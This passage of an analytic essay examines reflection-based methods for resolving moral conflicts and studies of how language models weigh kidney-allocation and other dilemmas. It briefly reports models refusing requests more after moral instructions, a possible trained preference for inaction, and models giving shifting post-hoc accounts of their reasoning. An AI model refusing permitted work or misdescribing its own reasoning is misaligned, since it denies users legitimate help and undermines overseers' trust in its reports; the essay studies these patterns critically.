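The cards may also hide some disagreements. One participant began by saying that abortion would be murder. The chatbot gave her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs, which she accepted "only with fellow Christians", a limit the card does not include. Participants also endorsed cards from other questions as often as cards from their own question, 38 per cent of the time in each case. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but we would also expect it if many cards were too agreeable to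 reject.

The study compared values that different people had expressed, but the same question could help one person with an inner conflict. Nadia might decide that both years and children mattered to her because of how much family life a death would destroy. This value would favour the patient with two young children, and if she thought it wiser than her earlier concerns, that would settle her conflict. If she found no such value, she would remain torn. About 4 per cent of conflicts in the study had no resolution, and the researchers left them open.

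### Whether people would defer to reflection

A designer who uses a process like these also has to ask whether people would accept a result they dislike. Researchers put this question to about 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, who were not representative of the US population. The workers rated seven endings to the sentence "A good social policy ...", including "comes from thinking really long about the issue" and "is the result of a debate between disagreeing, well-intentioned experts". The other endings mentioned democracy, happiness, consent, a team of experts, and friends and family.

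Participants rated these endings as they stood, and then for a future society in which everyone was well-meaning, well educated and much cleverer than the cleverest people today. They also rated them supposing the process in that society had reached the opposite of their own moral belief, and then the opposite of their belief about abortion. Even in the abortion case, participants on average agreed with every process except the one based on friends and family.

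This is surprising, because the same people disagreed sharply about abortion, and more than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years. They seem willing to accept a process that might overrule them even if they don't expect to change their own minds. However, most expected each process to bring society a little closer to their own views, which may have made them more likely to approve of it. People also tend to agree with statements presented to them in surveys. The questions were about policies for a whole society and did not mention AI, so we cannot conclude that people would accept an AI's resolution of their own conflicts.

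### Different routes and different designers

Reflection may lead to different conclusions depending on where it starts. Suppose Nadia considers the 15-year case first. She might adopt the principle that a condition someone was born with must never count, and later accept its harsh result in the one-month case. If she considers the one-month case first, she might decide that years must count whatever the cause, and later accept that the patient with the heart condition should lose in the 15-year case. Her views would be coherent either way, so we can't use coherence to choose between them. Yudkowsky expects that something similar could happen to a whole society, and this doesn't trouble him as long as every endpoint is a good place to live.

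The best reply is to treat as settled only the conclusions that several routes share. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that when there are several endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not decide for itself. A system could rely on Nadia's preference for 20 years over one month if she kept it on most routes, and record her as undecided about the 15-year case. This is harder with real people than with predictions of them, because the real Nadia can't forget the one-month case and start again. Researchers could show the cases to different people in different orders, but this would reveal how much order matters on average, not where Nadia would have ended up. Keeping options open is also impossible when there is one kidney and it must be allocated today.

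A designer's choices can matter as much as the order. If a man is prejudiced against foreigners and happy to be, Armstrong's procedure would keep his prejudice unless it rested on false beliefs. Yudkowsky's might remove it, since growing up further with others could have made him a different person. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the result would depend partly on the stories GPT-4 wrote for him. A designer who knew this could choose the procedure that gave the answer they wanted.

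Yudkowsky and Armstrong both reply that people's wishes about the procedure should be able to change it. This helps, but the designer still has influence because the original procedure determines which wishes the AI finds. A more convincing reply is that taking people's first answers is also a choice of procedure, and it gives a lot of power to whoever words the question. The objection is therefore a reason to publish the procedure and check whether small changes to it alter the results, not a reason to avoid reflection. Yudkowsky also suggests, as a test of fairness, that designers follow the advice they would give to a cautious opponent whose values they thought terrible, and few of us would tell such a person to trust their present convictions.

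### Whether people could endorse something wrong

The most basic objection is that people could reflect carefully and still endorse something wrong. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that much work on aligning AI tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". They compare this to concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The conclusion does not follow, because the premise describes only what people do.

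A designer could fill the gap with another premise, such as "machines ought to have our values", which Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The argument would then be valid, but they reject a premise of this kind as plainly false, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have accepted slavery. Designers who keep such examples out of the training data are relying on their own ethical principles and should defend them openly. The same applies to leaving race out of the Moral Machine, which was an ethical choice because a model might otherwise have learned racial prejudice. Asking professional ethicists would not avoid the problem, since we could not check whether their intuitions were right without some independent standard.

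They propose that ethical principles should come from reasoning, and that observation should supply the facts needed to apply them. One of their principles is respect for autonomy. Reasoning would establish that a hospital should not override a patient's wishes, but the hospital would still have to find out what the patient wishes.

The objection also applies to considered judgement, since "people would endorse this on reflection" is still a description of people. But considered judgement allows a better premise, that machines ought to do what people would endorse if they knew the facts and had resolved their inconsistencies. The examples of cheating and slavery count less against this premise, because many people who cheat think cheating is wrong, and defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. The premise could still be false, since a cruel person could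 be well informed and consistent.

The strongest defence of using considered judgement is that its critics need it too. A critic who objects that most people would endorse something terrible is applying their own standard, and Yudkowsky points out that this standard must also come from a human mind. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would answer that their principles follow from the logic of action, not from anyone's opinion. But philosophers disagree about whether such principles follow, and each has to judge the arguments by reflecting on them.

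This defence treats considered judgement as our best evidence about what is right, but evidence can mislead. A hospital might reasonably use people's considered judgements to weigh years of life against the needs of children, where there are serious reasons on both sides. It could also reasonably refuse to count a patient's race, even if a survey found that most people would endorse counting it after reflection. The hospital would then have to justify the moral principle behind its refusal, and no procedure for learning from respondents could provide that justification.

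## How current language models settle moral conflicts

Instead of surveying people about who should get a kidney, a hospital could ask a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot would answer within seconds, even if nobody had trained it on judgements about kidneys. Researchers have recently tested how language models settle moral conflicts and how closely their answers match people's. The models they tested all came out before September 2026, some in 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

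### Kidney patients

Dickerson and colleagues asked nine language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared their answers with those people had given in earlier studies. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. In 14 pairs, the patients differed in age, daily drinks or number of dependent children. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They agreed with people less often about children. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer children. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more children when nothing else differed, but their choices no longer matched people's when age or drinking also differed.

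A harder test used the eight kinds of patient from Freedman and colleagues' study of kidney exchange, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models agreed with people about which two kinds should come first and which two should come last. Among the four kinds in between, people usually put youth before light drinking but made exceptions, and might, for example, choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of the other facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

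Dickerson and colleagues conclude that people combine considerations more flexibly than these models do. However, the human figures pool the answers of 289 people, and a group can look flexible even if none of its members is. Suppose 45 per cent of respondents decide only by age, 30 per cent only by drinking and 25 per cent only by health, and they choose at random when the patients don't differ on that feature. If both patients were healthy, the group would favour a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker by 57.5 per cent to 42.5. If the young patient had had cancer, the group would favour the old one by 55 per cent to 45. The kidney interviews are better evidence that individuals balance several values, because most interviewees drew on more than one.

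The models' priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. In the main test, each model could see its earlier answers. When the researchers asked about each pair in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting light drinking before youth to putting youth strictly first. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, picked whichever one was labelled Patient A.

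Dickerson and colleagues also tested the models on the easy and controversial pairs from the research on how often people change their answers. On the easy pairs, the models and the people nearly all chose the same patient. On several controversial pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people had turned down. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. In the running case, more weight on years gained and less weight on children would both favour Patient A. Most of the people interviewed about a similar pair chose the patient with the dependent.

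### Models that rarely hesitate

About 17 per cent of people's answers to the 14 pairs went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, only 0.2 to 6 per cent of its answers differed from its usual choice. But this compares many people with one model, and a single person who judges an easy pair repeatedly also gives almost the same answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so it matters whether that model's answers reflect the spread of human views. This is a good reason to care about the difference, but it doesn't show that a model is less hesitant than a person.

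The option of tossing a coin provides better evidence. People often chose it when McElfresh and colleagues allowed it. The models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin toss with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models rarely chose these options either, although several kidney interviewees had wanted more information.

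The researchers also doubled the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then chose the coin almost every time, but this is not a sign of moral doubt, because they also frequently produced gibberish.

### Training and prompting models to choose as people do

Dickerson and colleagues tried two ways of bringing models closer to people. They first fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 kidney choices, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further choices from each person. In a separate test, they left the models unchanged and put 20 of one person's choices in the prompt, then asked the model to predict that person's other 20. The table shows the best result from each approach, as a percentage of correct predictions, next to simpler programs that learned from the same choices:

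| Predictor | What it learned from | Person had to choose | Person could toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | No kidney choices | 58 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 14B, fine-tuned | 3,960 choices by 132 people | 77 | 66 |
| Decision tree | The same 3,960 choices | 78 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 choices by one person, in the prompt | 64 | 54 |
| Small neural network | The same 20 choices | 82 | 76 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but only brought the language model level with a decision tree. Prompting hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by six or seven percentage points, while GPT-4o did worse with the person's choices than without them. The small neural network's score shows that 20 choices contain enough information to predict many of the others, so the language models failed to use it.

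After fine-tuning, the models also began to toss coins, which they had never done before, but usually on the wrong pairs. More than 60 per cent of their coin tosses were on pairs where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not toss a coin on more than 75 per cent of the pairs where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because one person may be torn over a pair that another finds easy, and the training examples described the two patients but did not identify the person choosing. The models could therefore learn how often people toss a coin, but not when a particular person would.

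### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices fit any ranking of moral values, even one that people don't share. They used seven principles: respect for authority, care for people's feelings, care for their physical safety, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each of the 21 pairs of principles, a model read one-sentence descriptions of two wrongs and had to say which was morally worse.

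The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from the most serious wrongs to the least, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 answers for each model. Between January and April 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it produces one, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" instead of asking each question many times. This method ruled out Claude, whose developer does not make these probabilities available. The researchers also had to switch off the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before they answer.

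Wasson and colleagues applied three standards. The loosest requires a ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair. A stricter standard raises this to 0.9. The third allows several rankings, as long as the model's probabilities could come from picking one at random each time and following it.

Suppose that a model has a two-thirds chance of judging disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than a loss of liberty, and a loss of liberty worse than disloyalty. No single ranking fits, because these judgements go round in a circle. But the model would produce exactly these probabilities if it followed each of these rankings a third of the time:

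- disloyalty, unfairness, loss of liberty
- unfairness, loss of liberty, disloyalty
- loss of liberty, disloyalty, unfairness.

Such a model would resemble a person who has several priorities and follows different ones on different days. A model can also pass the loosest standard and fail this one. Suppose it gives a 100% probability that disloyalty is worse than unfairness, and the same probability that unfairness is worse than a loss of liberty. Every ranking it draws on must then put disloyalty above a loss of liberty. If it gives only a 50% probability that disloyalty is worse than a loss of liberty, no mixture of rankings can explain its answers.

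The table shows how many sets of answers met each standard:

| Model | One ranking, at least 0.5 | One ranking, at least 0.9 | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Gemini, Llama and Grok combined | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The answers are far from random, although Wasson and colleagues stress how weak and unstable these rankings are. If coin tosses had decided the worse wrong in each of the 21 pairs, a ranking would have fitted only about one set of answers in 400, because seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings and the 21 pairs have about 2.1 million possible patterns of answers. Even the loosest standard makes no allowance for near-ties, since it counts a probability of 0.51 as a preference just as it does 0.99.

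A more serious problem is that swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the contradictions that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of descriptions, Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but it gave the same results in both orders for only three of its six groups. People's moral judgements also depend on order, and Wasson and colleagues say it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive to it than people are.

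These problems disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people had ranked them in an earlier study. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. Averaging inconsistent answers had produced a consistent ranking, the reverse of the haircut example, where averaging people who were each consistent produced a contradiction. Wasson and colleagues reasonably call the averaged ranking an artefact, since a user receives one answer to one wording, not an average. But if a model has a real ranking and also tends to pick whichever description comes first, averaging over the two orders would cancel that tendency and reveal the ranking.

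The rankings may also reflect how bad the particular acts were rather than which principles they violated. In every group of descriptions, people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the acts of disloyalty, so a model may have put physical harm first for that reason alone.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Wasson and colleagues connect their test to a distinction Haas and colleagues draw between moral performance and moral competence. Performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and competence is giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. A model could perform well by repeating verdicts common in its training text, and then fail on a case where one important fact is different.

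According to Wasson and colleagues, a model's choices must fit a ranking for it to have the kind of competence that involves weighing values, but fitting a ranking is not enough. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would fit a ranking perfectly, whichever description came first, without responding to anything moral. Fitting a ranking also doesn't show that a model judges as people do. Always giving the kidney to the younger patient is a consistent rule, but most people make exceptions to it.

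The need for a ranking is also debatable. The kidney interviewee who considered dependents only when the years were close was clearly weighing two values. But that rule can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, so a model that copied it exactly could fail the test.

Researchers could separate competence from performance by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a model chooses Patient A and says that Patient B's drinking might damage the new kidney. If this is the real reason, the model, like Ruth, should become less sure of its choice when it learns that Patient B has been through treatment. Its answer should stay the same when researchers reverse the order of the two patients. If a model passed many checks of both kinds on cases unlike those in its training text, it would be hard to argue that it was merely repeating familiar verdicts. The models in the kidney study and the ranking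 study often failed the order check.

A model's statements about its values are weaker evidence. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete wrongs. Their abstract answers explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in their concrete judgements, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people. Those models are now old, but newer models' explanations can be unreliable too. MINT Research also reports that Samway and colleagues (2025) gave 640 versions of the trolley problem to more than 50 models. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, but shifted towards consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. A designer could therefore get a different account of how a model had settled a conflict depending on when they asked.

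Another approach is to reword a dilemma and look for contradictions in the answers. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, did this with four dilemmas and three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). In one dilemma, a dying woman with dementia wakes up frightened every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago, and you tell her that he is at the grocery store. The researchers added a remark about duty, consequences or character, with three versions of each kind, and then asked, "Is this morally correct?" With the help of AI agents, they translated the answers into formal statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked whether answers to the same kind of remark conflicted.

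Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. The highest rate comes from the dementia case with remarks about duty, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Adding up the results for every dilemma gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent.

Even 18 per cent may overstate the problem, because the remarks changed the meaning of the question. According to one, lying to your mother violates a duty to tell the truth. According to another, telling her the truth puts a rule above your duty to protect her. The "this" in "Is this morally correct?" therefore refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second. Llama replied that the first depended on motivations and consequences, and that the second depended on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers counted these replies as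 conflicting, but a person could reasonably agree with both.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

The kidney study asked models who should get the kidney. A model might answer differently if asked what people would do, or what it would do itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares these questions. In each case, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from minor to critical. The researchers asked six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, whether it is right to report the crime and whether people report it. They also asked each model, "Do you report it?" The paper cites DailyDilemmas (2025) as an earlier benchmark of everyday conflicts.

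On average, the models answered more than 90 per cent of the time that reporting the crime was right, and also that they would report it themselves. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time, and less often when the criminal was close to the witness. In one case, a burglar turns out to be the witness's best friend. o3-mini answered that it was right to report him because friendship should not outweigh the responsibility to act, but predicted that people would not do so because of loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend.

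In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models took account of loyalty when predicting people's behaviour but gave it much less weight in their own decisions. Someone can believe that it is right to report a friend and also expect most people not to, so these answers do not contradict each other, although the paper treats them as inconsistent. Giving loyalty less weight is a fault only if loyalty is a good reason to keep quiet, and people disagree about that. The researchers point out that relational duties carry more moral weight in some cultures than in others.

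The study also has little evidence about what people would really do. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and their answers broadly matched the models' predictions, but the researchers asked them whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people would report it. The models' answers to "Do you report it?" are also hard to interpret, because a chatbot does not witness crimes and may be describing what an ideal person would do. Comparisons of differently trained versions of OLMo, an open model, suggest that the later stages of training may contribute to this preference for ideal answers.

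### Differences between developers and written guidance

Models from different developers can settle the same dilemma differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas that Benedict Brady created. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. Three models classify each response by majority vote according to whether it leans towards duties or outcomes.

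Anthropic's Claude models leaned most towards duties. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24 per cent of requests that would break a moral rule, and it would refuse a task rather than lie. Grok 4.2, from xAI, leaned most towards outcomes and carried out requests that other models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes, but they mostly avoided moral language and went by what the user wanted. A hospital that switched developers might therefore change how its software settled moral conflicts without anyone deciding to.

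These labels may not describe how the models reached their answers. Grok could carry out a dubious request because it expects good results, or because it does whatever users ask. Claude could refuse because of a rule, or because its training favours inaction when a request looks risky. Researchers use the CNI model to separate such explanations in people. A 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, cited in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, reports in its title that language models show "amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making", and a preference for inaction would be one such bias. Another weakness of Philosophy Bench is that its three judges, which are Claude, GPT and Gemini models, come from the same families as some of the models they assess.

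Some of the differences may reflect choices that developers have written down. Anthropic has published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. According to The Decoder, it calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics. Claude's behaviour in Philosophy Bench fits this, but the benchmark cannot show that the constitution caused it.

Companies that build products on a language model can add their own guidance to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message. In Philosophy Bench, such instructions changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers the most. Telling models to think in terms of duties made their answers much more sceptical of arguments from outcomes, while telling them to think in terms of outcomes had a weaker effect. Gemini also refused more requests after moral instructions of either kind.

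People can read written guidance and object to it, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. Guidance also affects how we should interpret differences between a model and people. If a developer deliberately asks for more honesty than people expect of each other, a model that tells fewer white lies than survey respondents would is doing what the developer intended. A choice like this does not explain why a model would pick whichever patient the prompt lists as Patient A. And even a clearly stated high standard of honesty does not help a model decide between a patient who would gain ten more years of life and one who has two young children.
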